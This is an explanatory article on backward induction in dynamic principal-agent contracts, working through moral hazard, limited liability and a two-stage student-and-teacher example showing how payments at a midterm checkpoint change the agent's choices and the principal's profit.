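# Backward induction in dynamic principal-agent contracts

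## What is a two-stage contract between a principal and an agent?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do work the principal cannot observe. For example, an employer can see whether software works, but not how many evenings the programmer spent on it. The agent makes the effort while the principal gets the benefit, so the agent has a reason to do less than the principal would like. Economists call this moral hazard. The usual remedy is a contract that ties pay to results the principal can see.

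In the simplest principal-agent problem, the agent acts once. Many real jobs have a checkpoint in the middle, such as a progress report or a midterm review, and the agent continues based on how things have gone so far. A two-stage contract covers such a job. The agent has two decisions to plan, and the sensible way to plan them is to settle the last one first, which is called backward induction.

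### One stage, one hidden action

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the one-stage model in its modern form. The agent chooses from a list of actions. Each action has a cost to the agent and a probability of leading to each outcome. Each outcome brings the principal a reward. The principal sees the outcome but never the action, which economists call a hidden action, so the contract can only set a payment for each outcome.

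Both parties are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. The agent's expected gain from an action is the expected payment minus the cost, and the principal's is the expected reward minus the expected payment. The payments cancel when these gains are added, so their sum is the expected reward minus the cost, called the welfare of the action. A contract influences which action the agent takes and divides the resulting welfare between the two parties.

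The survey's running example has three actions and three outcomes. The last column here is the average reward that each action brings the principal.

| | Outcome 1 (reward 0) | Outcome 2 (reward 1) | Outcome 3 (reward 7) | Cost to agent | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 |

Action 3 creates the most welfare, 6 − 2 = 4, compared with 3 for action 2 and 0 for action 1. Suppose the principal offers payments of (0, 1, 3) for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. The agent then earns 2 on average from action 2, or 1 after its cost, and 8/3 on average from action 3, or 2/3 after its cost. So the agent picks action 2, and the principal keeps 4 − 2 = 2.

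The problem is the payment of 1 for outcome 2, which mostly rewards the lesser effort because that outcome occurs half the time under action 2 and only one time in six under action 3. If the principal removes it and offers (0, 0, 3), the agent's gain drops to 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 from action 2 and to 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 from action 3. The agent is now willing to take action 3, and the principal keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. This is the best contract available. A fixed share of the reward, probably the simplest kind of performance pay, would get the principal no more than 3.

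The principal's profit of 3.5 depends on the standard assumption that an indifferent agent chooses the action the principal prefers. Under (0, 0, 3) the agent gains the same from actions 2 and 3, and if it chose action 2, the principal would get 2.5. The usual justification for the assumption is that a slightly higher payment removes the tie. At a payment of 3.01 for outcome 3, the agent strictly prefers action 3, and the principal's profit falls by less than 0.01. But at 2.99 the agent strictly prefers action 2, and the principal's profit falls to about 2.5. A principal who is slightly wrong about a cost or a probability can suffer a similar loss, which is one reason Dütting and colleagues describe optimal contracts as brittle.

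A contract is incentive compatible (IC) for an action if that action is at least as good for the agent as any other. It is individually rational (IR) if the agent expects at least as much from it as from the outside option, which is whatever the agent gets by refusing the contract. The basic model sets the outside option at zero. Action 1 is a null action, meaning that it costs the agent nothing. Limited liability means that payments run only from principal to agent, so no payment is negative. With a null action and limited liability, every IC contract is also IR, because the agent can always take the null action and get at least zero.

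Without limited liability, the example would have a trivial solution. The principal could sell the agent the whole project for 4 and let the agent keep whatever reward arrives. The payments would be (−4, −3, 3). Action 3 would give the agent 6 − 4 − 2 = 0, action 2 would give −1 and action 1 would give −4, so the agent would choose action 3 and the principal would keep all 4 units of welfare. But this requires an agent who can pay 4 in advance or after a failure. Once limited liability rules that out, the agent keeps 0.5 beyond its costs and its outside option, a surplus that economists call a rent. A principal who could see the action would pay 2 for action 3 and nothing for the others, and would keep the full 4, so the principal loses 0.5 here because the action is hidden.

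### Adding a checkpoint

In *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, Zhang and Fang (2026) model a job split into two stages.

| Step | What happens | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The principal announces a contract and commits to it | Both |
| 2 | The agent chooses an initial action and bears its cost | Agent only |
| 3 | An intermediate state occurs, with odds that depend on the initial action | Both |
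| 4 | The agent chooses a final action and bears its cost | Agent only |
| 5 | An outcome occurs, with odds that depend on the state and the final action | Both |
| 6 | The principal receives the reward and pays what the contract promises for the outcome | Both |

One example is a student who writes a program for a teacher and gives a presentation halfway through. The student can work or coast both before and after the presentation. Coasting is the null action, which takes no effort. The intermediate state is a pass or a fail on the presentation. The teacher earns a reward only if the finished program succeeds, so a pass has no value to the teacher in itself, but success is much more likely after one.

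The odds at step 5 depend on the intermediate state and the final action, but not on the initial action. Two students who have both failed the presentation face identical prospects, even if one worked for weeks and was unlucky while the other did nothing. Effort already spent can't be recovered, so an agent at an intermediate state can choose its final action without considering how it got there, which keeps the planning simple.

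An action profile is a full plan for the agent, with one initial action and one final action for every intermediate state. An example is "work at first, then coast after a pass and work after a fail." The profile must cover even states that may never occur, because the value of the initial action depends on what the agent would do in each of them. With two initial actions, two states and two final actions in each state, the student has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles to choose from.

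The principal can now also base the contract on the intermediate state, and Zhang and Fang compare three types of contract. A standard contract ignores the intermediate state and pays only according to the final outcome. When the only outcomes are success and failure, it is usually a single payment *t* for success. A pay-halfway contract adds an intermediate transfer *b*, which the agent receives on reaching a given intermediate state, such as a bonus for passing the presentation. A terminate-halfway contract pays according to the final outcome but lists intermediate states at which the project ends, with no further payment to the agent and no reward for the principal. Limited liability applies to all three, so the teacher can withhold a bonus or stop the project but cannot fine the student for a bad presentation.

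Commitment in step 1 means that the principal cannot change the terms later. This is a strong assumption for a contract with a checkpoint, because the middle of the project is when a principal might want to reconsider the terms.

### Where the model comes from

The two conditions on the agent go back at least to *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979). The principal there picks a rule for sharing the payoff, subject to one constraint that guarantees the agent a minimum expected utility and another that lets the agent choose its own best action. In a footnote, Holmstrom assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. The difficulty in this model arises because the agent dislikes risk, and pay based on results depends on luck as well as effort. With a risk-neutral agent the problem would go away, much as it does when the principal can sell the project. The newer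 models assume a risk-neutral agent, and the difficulty comes from limited liability instead. Holmstrom also proved that, in his setting, any extra information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. This gives a principal good reason to take an interest in a midterm review.

Economists at the time often required only that the agent's utility be at a stationary point, a weaker condition than the agent choosing a best action. James Mirrlees had shown that this shortcut is generally invalid. In *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, Grossman and Hart (1983) avoided it by finding the best way to induce each action separately. The linear programs that principals can now solve, one per action, descend from that idea. Hart and Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for contract theory (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Oliver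 Hart and Bengt Holmström*, 2016).

William Rogerson extended the principal-agent model to two periods in *Repeated Moral Hazard* (1985). The agent works twice and produces an output each time. The first wage depends on the first output, the second wage can depend on both, and the agent can adjust its second effort after seeing the first output. Rogerson's main result is that the best contract has memory, meaning that good work in period one should still raise pay in period two. Georgiadis gives a short version of the argument in *Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems*.

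To see why, imagine that the principal trims the agent's utility from the first wage by a sliver and adds the same sliver to the second, whatever the second output turns out to be. The agent's incentives do not change. If the contract was already the best one, the swap cannot save the principal any money in either direction, and this forces the equation

1/u′(w₁) = E[1/u′(w₂) | first output],

where u′ is the agent's marginal utility of money and w₁ and w₂ are the wages. Now suppose the second wage ignored the first output. The right-hand side would then be a constant, so the first wage would have to be constant too, and nothing would reward the agent's effort in period one.

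In Rogerson's model, only pay connects the two periods. Output in the first period doesn't affect how productive the agent's effort is in the second, and the principal earns something in each period. In Zhang and Fang's model, the principal earns only at the end, and the first stage matters because it changes the probabilities of the outcomes in the second.

### Working backwards

Backward induction applies to any sequence of decisions with a last step. You start at the end and find the best choice in every situation that could arise there. You then replace each situation with the value of its best choice and do the same one step earlier, until only the first decision is left.

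Suppose a fruit grower can spray the trees in spring at a cost of 2. Spraying raises the chance of a good crop from 1/4 to 3/4. In autumn the grower sees the crop and sells it either at the fresh market, which pays 8 for a good crop and 1 for a poor one, or to a juice press, which pays 5 for either.

```
SPRING           SUMMER               AUTUMN

spray (cost 2) --+-- 3/4 good crop --+-- fresh market  8
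                 |                   +-- juice press   5
                 |
                 +-- 1/4 poor crop --+-- fresh market  1
                                     +-- juice press   5

don't spray -----+-- 1/4 good crop --+-- fresh market  8
                 |                   +-- juice press   5
                 |
                 +-- 3/4 poor crop --+-- fresh market  1
                                     +-- juice press   5
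```

In autumn the grower does best to send a good crop to the fresh market for 8 and a poor one to the press for 5. So in spring the grower can value a good crop at 8 and a poor one at 5, and ignore the other branches. Spraying gives 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 5 − 2 = 5.25. Not spraying gives 1/4 × 8 + 3/4 × 5 = 5.75, so the grower doesn't spray.

Without the juice press, the grower would spray. A poor crop would be worth only 1, so spraying would give 4.25 and not spraying 2.75. The press takes only poor crops, and only in autumn, but it changes the grower's decision in spring because it makes a poor crop less bad. Similarly, in a contract, the prospect of generous terms after a failed review can weaken the agent's reason to work for a pass.

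Backward induction also reduces the number of evaluations the agent must make. An agent with three initial actions, ten intermediate states and three final actions in each state has 3 × 3¹⁰ = 177,147 action profiles. Working backwards, the agent evaluates 30 final actions and then 3 initial actions.

Backward induction is older than contract theory. Arthur Cayley used it in 1875 to work out when to stop drawing for a better prize. Game theory textbooks often credit Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess, but Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper and found no backward induction in it. The earliest proof by backward induction they could identify is in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book.

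In a two-stage contract, the agent is in the grower's position, except that the principal has chosen the payments at the ends of the branches. The principal moves before the agent and so has to reason back one step further. For each possible contract, the principal predicts which action profile the agent will choose, and then decides which contract to offer.

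## How does the agent work out its best actions?

To predict what an agent will do under a contract, the principal has to repeat the agent's calculation. Zhang and Fang describe the calculation in two steps, first for the final actions and then for the initial action.

### The two steps

The calculation uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| i | an initial action | the agent's choice |
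| s | an intermediate state | chance, given i |
| j | a final action | the agent's choice at s |
| m | a final outcome | chance, given s and j |
| c(i) | cost of initial action i | the job |
| c(s,j) | cost of final action j at state s | the job |
| F(i,s) | probability that initial action i leads to state s | the job |
| P(s,j,m) | probability that final action j at state s leads to outcome m | the job |
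| t(m) | payment for outcome m | the contract |
| b(s) | intermediate transfer for reaching state s | the contract |
| q(s) | chance that the principal ends the project at state s | the contract |

**Step 1.** At each state s, the agent compares its final actions. For each one it multiplies every payment by its probability, adds the results and subtracts the cost of the action. The largest total is the continuation value of the state, U(s), which is the most the agent can expect to gain from there onwards:

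U(s) = max over j of [ Σₘ P(s,j,m) × t(m) − c(s,j) ]

**Step 2.** The agent then works out the value V(i) of each initial action and picks the action with the highest value:

V(i) = Σₛ F(i,s) × (1 − q(s)) × (U(s) + b(s)) − c(i)

When the agent reaches state s, the project continues with probability 1 − q(s). If it continues, the agent collects the transfer b(s) and can expect to gain U(s) more; otherwise it gets neither. The agent multiplies the expected payoff in each state by the probability of reaching that state, adds up the results and subtracts c(i), which it incurs whatever happens later.

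Neither b(s) nor q(s) appears in step 1. When the agent chooses its final action, it already has its transfer and the project is still running, so neither can affect that choice. They can affect the initial action, because they change how much the agent wants to reach each state.

In Zhang and Fang's terminate-halfway contract, q(s) is always 0 or 1, because the contract lists the states at which the project ends. A value in between would describe an agent unsure whether the principal will stop the project, and the calculation would be the same. Under a standard contract, b(s) and q(s) are zero at every state, so V(i) is the average of the continuation values minus the cost of the initial action.

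### The student and the midterm presentation

In Zhang and Fang's example of a student who writes a program for a teacher, a successful program is worth 5 to the teacher and a failed one is worth nothing.

| When | Choice | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the presentation | work | 1.8 | pass with probability 0.9, otherwise fail |
| | coast | 0 | fail for certain |
| After a pass | work | 1 | the program succeeds for certain |
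| | coast | 0 | the program succeeds for certain |
| After a fail | work | 2 | the program succeeds with probability 0.8 |
| | coast | 0 | the program succeeds with probability 0.1 |

Suppose the teacher promises 2.5 for a successful program and nothing otherwise. After a pass, coasting gives the student 2.5 and working gives 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the student would coast, and U(pass) = 2.5. After a fail, coasting gives 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 and working gives 0.8 × 2.5 − 2 = 0. The student would coast there too, and U(fail) = 0.25.

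Now the student can choose the initial action. Working gives 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 − 1.8 = 0.475. Coasting leads to a certain fail, which is worth 0.25. So the student works before the presentation and coasts after it, whatever the result.

With so few choices, it's easy to check this against every possible plan:

| Before the presentation | After a pass | After a fail | Student's expected gain |
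|---|---|---|---|
| work | coast | coast | 0.475 |
| work | coast | work | 0.45 |
| work | work | coast | −0.425 |
| work | work | work | −0.45 |
| coast | either | coast | 0.25 |
| coast | either | work | 0 |

The eight action profiles need only six rows because some of them give the same gain. A student who coasts at the start never passes, so what the student planned to do after a pass has no effect on the gain.

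### Why no other plan does better

Although the two steps settle one choice at a time, the agent can't do better by changing the initial action and some final actions together, and the proof is short.

Take any action profile, with initial action i and a final action jₛ planned for each state s. Write u(s,j) for what the agent expects to gain at state s from final action j, after its cost. The whole profile then gives the agent

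Σₛ F(i,s) × (1 − q(s)) × (u(s,jₛ) + b(s)) − c(i).

By definition, U(s) is at least u(s,jₛ) at every state. The factors F(i,s) and 1 − q(s) are never negative, so replacing each u(s,jₛ) with U(s) cannot lower the sum. The replacement turns the expression into V(i), so no profile gives the agent more than the highest V(i), which is the amount the two-step plan gives.

The proof assumes that costs and probabilities after the checkpoint depend only on the state. Suppose that early work tires the student, so that working after a fail costs 3 for a student who worked before the presentation and 2 for one who coasted. With a payment of 3 for success, the tired student would coast after a fail and expect 0.3, while the rested student would work and expect 0.4, so U(fail) is no longer a single number. The student can still work backwards by treating "failed after working" and "failed after coasting"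 as two separate states. But the teacher sees only a fail, so the contract must offer the same payments in both states.

The proof also compares plans using the best action at every state, including states that the agent's plan never reaches. The example with the payment of 2.5 shows why this matters. A student who plans to coast at first, work after a pass and coast after a fail gains 0.25. Changing only the initial action lowers the gain to −0.425, and changing only the action after a fail lowers it to 0. Changing only the action after a pass leaves it at 0.25, because the student never passes. No single change raises the gain, but changing both the initial action and the action after a pass raises it to 0.475.

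The student mistakenly plans to spend 1 on work after a pass, even though the program would succeed anyway. This makes a pass look worth 1.5 instead of 2.5, so early work looks like a bad idea. The mistake doesn't lower the student's payoff as long as the student coasts, so the student can't find it by looking at the gain from the current plan. The student finds it in Step 1, which requires working out what would be best after a pass as if the pass had already happened.

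For this reason, game theorists define a strategy as a complete plan. *Sequential Games* (2026), part of a game theory textbook from Bocconi University, explains that a strategy includes instructions even for situations that the strategy itself rules out. The book also describes two standards for a plan. The first is that the plan is best when judged from the start, so it has to be best only in situations the player expects to reach with positive probability. The second is that it is best when judged from every situation that could arise. At a payment of 2, the student's best plan is to coast throughout, which gives 0.2. A student who coasts but plans to work after a pass also gets 0.2, so that plan meets the first standard, but it fails the second because working after a pass is not the best choice. Backward induction always produces a plan that meets the second standard.

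The same result holds for jobs with more than two stages. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, proves it by undoing changes one at a time. Suppose no single change to a plan helps, judged from the point where the agent would make it, but some other plan is better. Switching the better plan back to the original choice at the last point where the two plans differ can't make it worse, because a single change to the original plan at that point doesn't help. Repeating this until only one difference is left gives a plan that is still better than the original, so that one change must help, which contradicts the starting assumption. Ray credits the principle to the mathematician David Blackwell, who published it in 1965.

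*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin et al., 2026) uses the same calculation for an agent that acts over many steps. It sets the value after the last step to zero and works backward. At each step, an action's value is the expected payment for reaching the next state, plus the expected value of being there, minus the action's cost. With two steps and no termination, this is the formula for V(i). The agent calculates these expectations from its own beliefs, which can be wrong in this model, so the principal has to predict the agent's actions from those beliefs.

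### How much work this saves

Zhang and Fang count N₁ × N₂ˢ action profiles, where N₁ is the number of initial actions, N₂ is the number of final actions at each state and S is the number of states. An agent that works backwards computes only S × N₂ values in step 1 and N₁ in step 2. With 5 initial actions, 5 final actions at each state and 10 states, there are 48,828,125 profiles, but the agent computes only 55 values, 50 in step 1 and 5 in step 2.

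The difference grows quickly with the number of states. A computer checking a million profiles per second would get through those 48.8 million in under a minute. With 20 states it would need about 15 years, while backward induction would compute 105 values. The student gains almost nothing from the method because, with only two states, there are eight profiles to compare and six values to compute.

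The mathematician Richard Bellman built a general theory around this saving. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) argues that someone in the middle of a long process only needs to know what to do in the current situation, not the whole sequence of decisions in advance. Listing every possible sequence and picking the best therefore requires too much information, and Bellman calls it "virtually impossible" when decisions have random results.

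Bellman's alternative rests on what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the situation it led to. The student can therefore work out the best response to a fail once and use it when valuing either initial action.

### The best standard contract for the student

The teacher wants to know how the student's plan changes with the payment for success, *t*. Paying *x* after a failure and *t* after a success is the same as paying *x* regardless and adding *t* − *x* for success. Only the added part affects what the student does, so the teacher pays nothing for failure.

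After a pass, the student coasts and gets *t*, so U(pass) = *t*. After a fail, coasting gives 0.1*t* and working gives 0.8*t* − 2. Working is at least as good when 0.7*t* ≥ 2, which means *t* ≥ 20/7, or about 2.86.

Before the presentation, working costs 1.8 and raises the chance of a pass from 0 to 0.9. It is worthwhile when

0.9 × (U(pass) − U(fail)) ≥ 1.8,

so a pass has to be worth at least 2 more to the student than a fail. Below *t* = 20/7, the student would coast after a fail, and the difference is *t* − 0.1*t* = 0.9*t*. This reaches 2 at *t* = 20/9, or about 2.22. Above 20/7, the student would work after a fail, and the difference is *t* − (0.8*t* − 2) = 0.2*t* + 2, which is always more than 2. So the student works before the presentation at every payment from 20/9 upwards.

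Extra pay does much less to encourage early work once *t* is above 20/7, because the student would then try to rescue the program after a fail. A higher payment therefore raises the value of a fail almost as much as the value of a pass. Each extra unit of *t* widens the difference between the two values by 0.9 when *t* is below 20/7, but by only 0.2 when it is above.

These two thresholds split the possible payments into three ranges:

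| Payment for success | Student's plan | Chance of success | Teacher's best profit in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 20/9 | coast throughout | 0.10 | 0.50, at *t* = 0 |
| from 20/9 up to 20/7 | work, then coast | 0.91 | 2.53, at *t* = 20/9 |
| 20/7 or more | work, then work again only after a fail | 0.98 | 2.10, at *t* = 20/7 |

The teacher's profit is the chance of success times 5 − *t*. The student's plan stays the same within each range, so paying more than the lowest payment in the range only lowers the profit. This leaves three payments to compare. Dütting and colleagues use the same shortcut for contracts that pay the agent a fixed share of the reward. The best payment here is 20/9, which is a 4/9 share of the reward.

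At *t* = 20/9, the teacher's profit is 0.91 × (5 − 20/9), or about 2.53, and the student expects 0.91 × 20/9 − 1.8 = 2/9, or about 0.22. The student gets this rent because coasting throughout takes no effort and still has a 0.1 chance of success, which gives 0.1 × 20/9 = 2/9. The teacher has to make working worth at least that much.

Limited liability prevents the teacher from fining the student. If fines were allowed, the teacher could eliminate the student's rent by paying 2 for success and fining the student 2/9 for failure. The student would still receive 20/9 more for success than for failure, and so would still be willing to work. The student's expected gain would be zero, and the teacher's profit would rise to 2.75.

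The best standard contract is also inefficient, because the student coasts after a fail. Working would raise the chance of success by 0.7, which is worth 3.5 to the teacher and costs the student 2. To get the student to work after a fail, the teacher would have to raise the payment to 20/7 for every successful program, including those that follow a pass and would have succeeded anyway. The expected payment would rise from 2.02 to 2.80, while the expected reward would rise by only 0.35.

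### What happens at ties

At the teacher's best payment, 20/9, the student is indifferent between working and coasting before the presentation. The figure of 2.53 is correct only if the student then works, as the teacher prefers. If the student coasts instead, the chance of success is 0.1 and the teacher's profit is 0.1 × (5 − 20/9), or about 0.28.

As in the one-stage problem, a slightly higher payment breaks the tie. If the teacher pays 0.01 more, working is better for the student by 0.0081, and the teacher's profit falls by only 0.0091. But if the student resolves ties against the teacher, there is no best contract, because any payment above 20/9 gets the student to work and a payment slightly closer to 20/9 is always better for the teacher. Zhang and Fang suggest that the principal can settle ties by recommending an action, since an indifferent agent loses nothing by following it.

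Ties can also arise in step 1. At *t* = 20/7, a student who has failed the presentation gets 2/7 from either working or coasting. U(fail) is therefore 2/7 whichever the student chooses, and the tie does not affect the initial action. *Sequential Games* states that, in general, if several actions are tied in several situations, every combination of them is equally good for the player, because the earlier choices depend only on the size of the best gain. The principal can still prefer one tied action to another. Here the teacher's profit is 2.10 if the student works after a fail and 1.95 if the student coasts.

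The tie before the presentation is more dangerous because, as in the best one-stage contract, a small error in the estimated cost of effort can make the student coast. If early work costs the student 1.85 instead of 1.8, the student will work only for a payment of at least about 2.28. A teacher who offers 20/9 (about 2.22) would then make a profit of 0.28, because the student would coast. A teacher who offers 2.3 would make 2.46.

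The agent may also settle for an action that is only close to the best. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) studies an agent that might take any action whose expected gain is within δ of the best, including whichever of these is worst for the principal. For the student, with δ = 0.01, the teacher needs to pay just over 2.235, and the teacher's profit is still about 2.52.

The paper also bounds the principal's loss in any one-stage problem with rewards between 0 and 1. The principal can take the contract that would be best for a perfectly careful agent and move each payment a fraction √δ of the way towards the full reward. The agent then receives a larger share of what its action produces, so it can't settle for an action much worse for the principal without losing more than δ itself. With this contract, the principal loses at most 2√δ − δ, which is 0.19 when δ is 0.01.

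## How does a payment at the intermediate state change the first action?

Under the best standard contract, the student earns a rent of 2/9 because coasting throughout has a one-in-ten chance of success. The teacher would rather pay for early work without also paying for that luck. A payment for passing the presentation makes this possible, because a student who coasts beforehand never passes.

### What a transfer can and cannot change

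When the agent chooses its final action, it already has any transfer b(s), so the transfer can change only the initial action. Leaving termination aside, the difference in value between two initial actions i and k is

V(i) − V(k) = Σₛ [F(i,s) − F(k,s)] × (U(s) + b(s)) − [c(i) − c(k)].

When the agent compares actions i and k, the transfer at each state s is multiplied by F(i,s) − F(k,s), the difference in the chance of reaching that state. If both actions reach the state equally often, the transfer has no effect on the comparison. Paying the same amount at every state also has no effect, because the differences add up to zero. To encourage action i over action k, the principal has to pay at a state that i reaches more often than k does, and the project need not be going well in that state.

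The formula does not depend on the date of the payment. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) studies a long project whose progress both parties can observe, with an agent who can save and borrow on the same terms as the principal. Pay under the optimal contract depends on how the project went, but the principal can pay it all at once when the project succeeds or stops. The teacher could likewise promise a bonus for passing and pay it at the end of term, regardless of what happened to the program. The date matters if the agent can take the money and leave.

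### The student's bonus for passing

In Zhang and Fang's example of a pay-halfway contract, the teacher pays 2 for a pass and 0.1 for a successful program. The student coasts after the presentation either way, so U(pass) = 0.1 and U(fail) = 0.01. Working early gives the student 0.9 × (0.1 + 2) + 0.1 × 0.01 − 1.8 = 0.091, while coasting gives 0.01, so the student works. The teacher earns 0.9 × (5 − 2.1) + 0.01 × (5 − 0.1) = 2.659, more than the 2.53 from the best standard contract.

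The teacher can do better still by paying 2 for a pass and nothing for success. Early work then gives the student 0.9 × 2 − 1.8 = 0, the same as coasting, and the student works because an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. The teacher earns 0.9 × (5 − 2) + 0.01 × 5 = 2.75, and the student earns no rent. With payments for success alone, the teacher could reach 2.75 only by fining the student for failure.

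The payment for success is a waste here. When *t* is below 20/7, the student coasts after a fail, and works early if 0.9 × (*t* + *b* − 0.1*t*) ≥ 1.8. The smallest transfer that gets the student to work early is therefore *b* = 2 − 0.9*t*, and the teacher's expected payment is 0.91*t* + 0.9*b* = 1.8 + 0.1*t*. The 1.8 compensates the student for working early, and the 0.1*t* is what a student who coasted throughout would expect to collect.

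| Payment for success | Smallest transfer for a pass | Teacher's profit | Student's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/9 | 0 | 2.53 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.91 | 2.74 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.75 | 0 |

No contract without fines can give the teacher a profit above 2.75. The only plan that creates more welfare than this also has the student work after a failed presentation, and its welfare is 2.9. To get that work, the teacher must pay at least 20/7 more for success than for failure after a failed presentation. A student who coasted at the start would then expect at least 2/7, so the teacher must leave the student at least that much. This caps the teacher's profit at 2.9 − 2/7, or about 2.61.

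The tie at a transfer of 2 is also less risky for the teacher than the one at 20/9. If the student breaks the tie by coasting, the teacher pays nothing and earns 0.5, compared with 0.28 under the standard contract.

The payment for success can be zero only because a program that passes the presentation succeeds without further work. If coasting after a pass led to success half the time, the teacher would have to pay at least 2 for success to make the final work worth its cost of 1, and no transfer could replace that payment.

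### What an intermediate state reveals

The principal can learn from an intermediate state how likely the final actions available there are to produce a good outcome, and what the agent did first. A passed presentation reveals both, since success is certain after it and only a student who worked can pass. Zhang and Fang separate the two kinds of information by studying three special processes.

| Process | Defining feature | What the state adds to the outcome | Gain from a transfer |
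|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | each outcome can follow only one state | nothing | none |
| Stochastic first stage | there is only one initial action | the state's promise | none |
| Deterministic first stage | each initial action leads to one state for certain | the state's promise and the initial action | can be of order N₁ × N₂ |

In one example of a tree process, a publisher brings out a manuscript in hardback if it passes a review and in paperback if it fails, so the book's format reveals the result of the review. The publisher can then replace a transfer for passing with an equal addition to the payment for every hardback outcome, regardless of sales. An author who has passed will get the addition whatever happens next, so it doesn't affect the final action. It raises the value of a pass by the same amount as the transfer did, so the initial action and the expected payment stay the same.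 Termination doesn't help the publisher here either, because instead of stopping a project it can pay nothing for the outcomes that follow the state where it would have stopped, and keep any reward that still arrives.

This fits Holmstrom's result on the value of information, which Xia (2025) states more exactly in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*. Extra signals always lower the cost of hidden action if and only if the existing signals are not a sufficient statistic for them, meaning the extra signals contain something new about the action. In a tree process, the outcome already contains all the information in the state.

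When the first stage is stochastic, the agent does not choose an initial action, so a transfer has no such choice to influence. A transfer cannot influence the final action either, so the principal can cancel every transfer and save the money without changing what the agent does.

The state can still be useful when the first action doesn't affect it. Suppose luck alone decides the student's presentation, with a 0.6 chance of a pass, and everything afterwards is as before. The best standard contract pays nothing, which gives a 0.64 chance of success and a profit of 3.2. Paying 20/7 for success would get the student to work after a fail, but the teacher would also pay it after every pass, and the profit would drop to 1.97. If the teacher could pay 20/7 for success only after a fail, the profit would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.8 × (5 − 20/7), or about 3.69.

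The pay-halfway contract rules this out because its payment for success is the same in every state. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020), by Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, makes the same comparison for agents of different types, which play the role that states play here. A principal who can see each agent's type and write a separate contract for each type earns at least as much as one who offers everyone the same contract.

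### The largest gains

With a deterministic first stage, the state reveals the initial action, so the principal can pay for that action almost as if it were visible. Zhang and Fang use this to construct an example in which the principal earns far more with a transfer at the intermediate state than with any standard contract. In a small version with N₁ = 2 and N₂ = 2, two initial actions are free and lead to states A and B, where the agent has two costly final actions and a null action that achieves nothing. A third initial action costs 111,110 and leads to state C, where every final action is free and equally good. Only success brings a reward.

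| What the agent does | Cost | Expected reward | Welfare | Principal's profit from a standard contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cheaper final action | 10 | 11 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A, dearer final action | 110 | 112 | 2 | 1.11 |
| B, cheaper final action | 1,110 | 1,113 | 3 | 1.11 |
| B, dearer final action | 11,110 | 11,114 | 4 | 1.11 |
| C | 111,110 | 111,115 | 5 | 1.11 |

Each row adds ten times as much cost as the row before but increases welfare by only 1. To move the agent from the second row to the third, the principal must raise the expected payment by 1,000, while the expected reward rises by 1,001. The agent's share of the reward must therefore be at least 1000/1001, which leaves the principal at most 1/1001 of 1,113, or about 1.11. The same happens in every row. A transfer of 111,110 at state C, with no other payments, covers the cost of getting there and gives the agent nothing for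 going to A or B, so the principal keeps the whole welfare of 5.

As actions are added to the table, the principal earns N₁ × N₂ + 1 with the transfer but stays close to 1 with a standard contract. In Zhang and Fang's appendix, the steps start at N₂ + 1 instead of 1, so the principal could earn N₂ + 1 with a standard contract from the lowest step alone. Starting at 1, as in the table, gives the factor stated in their theorem. Dütting and colleagues' survey describes a similar construction for one-stage jobs, in which the principal keeps exactly 1 under any contract that pays the agent a fixed share of the reward, while welfare grows with the number of actions.

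These numbers are extreme. To get the agent to C, a standard contract would pay only 3.89 more than the transfer does, out of a total of over 111,000. That difference is most of the profit only because the reward barely exceeds the cost, and a cost one part in 20,000 higher would reduce the welfare to zero. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, show that in one-stage problems a fixed share does very badly only if there are many actions, a huge spread in expected rewards and a huge spread in costs. They add that few if any of the popular versions of the model have all three.

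The gain from any contract is also limited. Zhang and Fang prove that welfare is at most of order S × N₁ × N₂ times the profit of the best standard contract. The agent never accepts less than zero, so the principal's profit cannot exceed welfare under any contract, and the same limit holds for transfers and for termination.

The proof follows the agent's plan as the principal raises the agent's share of the reward, α, from 0 to 1. Suppose that at some α the agent is indifferent between its old plan, with expected reward R and cost c, and a new one with R′ and c′. Then αR′ − c′ = αR − c, and rearranging gives

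(R′ − c′) − (R − c) = (1 − α)(R′ − R) ≤ (1 − α)R′.

The left side is the rise in welfare, and the right side is the principal's profit from offering that share. Each change of plan therefore raises welfare by at most the profit from the best standard contract. At α = 1 the agent receives the whole reward and picks the plan with the most welfare. The maximum welfare is therefore at most the number of plans the agent passes through times the best standard profit.

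Backward induction limits the number of action profiles the agent passes through as α rises. At each state the agent moves through its final actions in order and never returns to one it has left, so it changes its final action at most S × (N₂ − 1) times over all states. Between these changes only the initial action can vary, and it takes at most N₁ values. With 5 initial actions, 5 final actions and 10 states, the agent passes through at most 5 × 41 = 205 of its 48,828,125 action profiles. The student passes through three, and the maximum welfare of 2.9 is only 1.15 times the best standard profit.

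The limits for the special processes are tighter. With a deterministic first stage, the factor is of order N₂ times the smaller of S and N₁, and the example with the transfer at C reaches this limit up to a constant factor. With a stochastic first stage, the factor is of order S × N₂, and there is no gain from transfers.

### A big saving that barely raises profit

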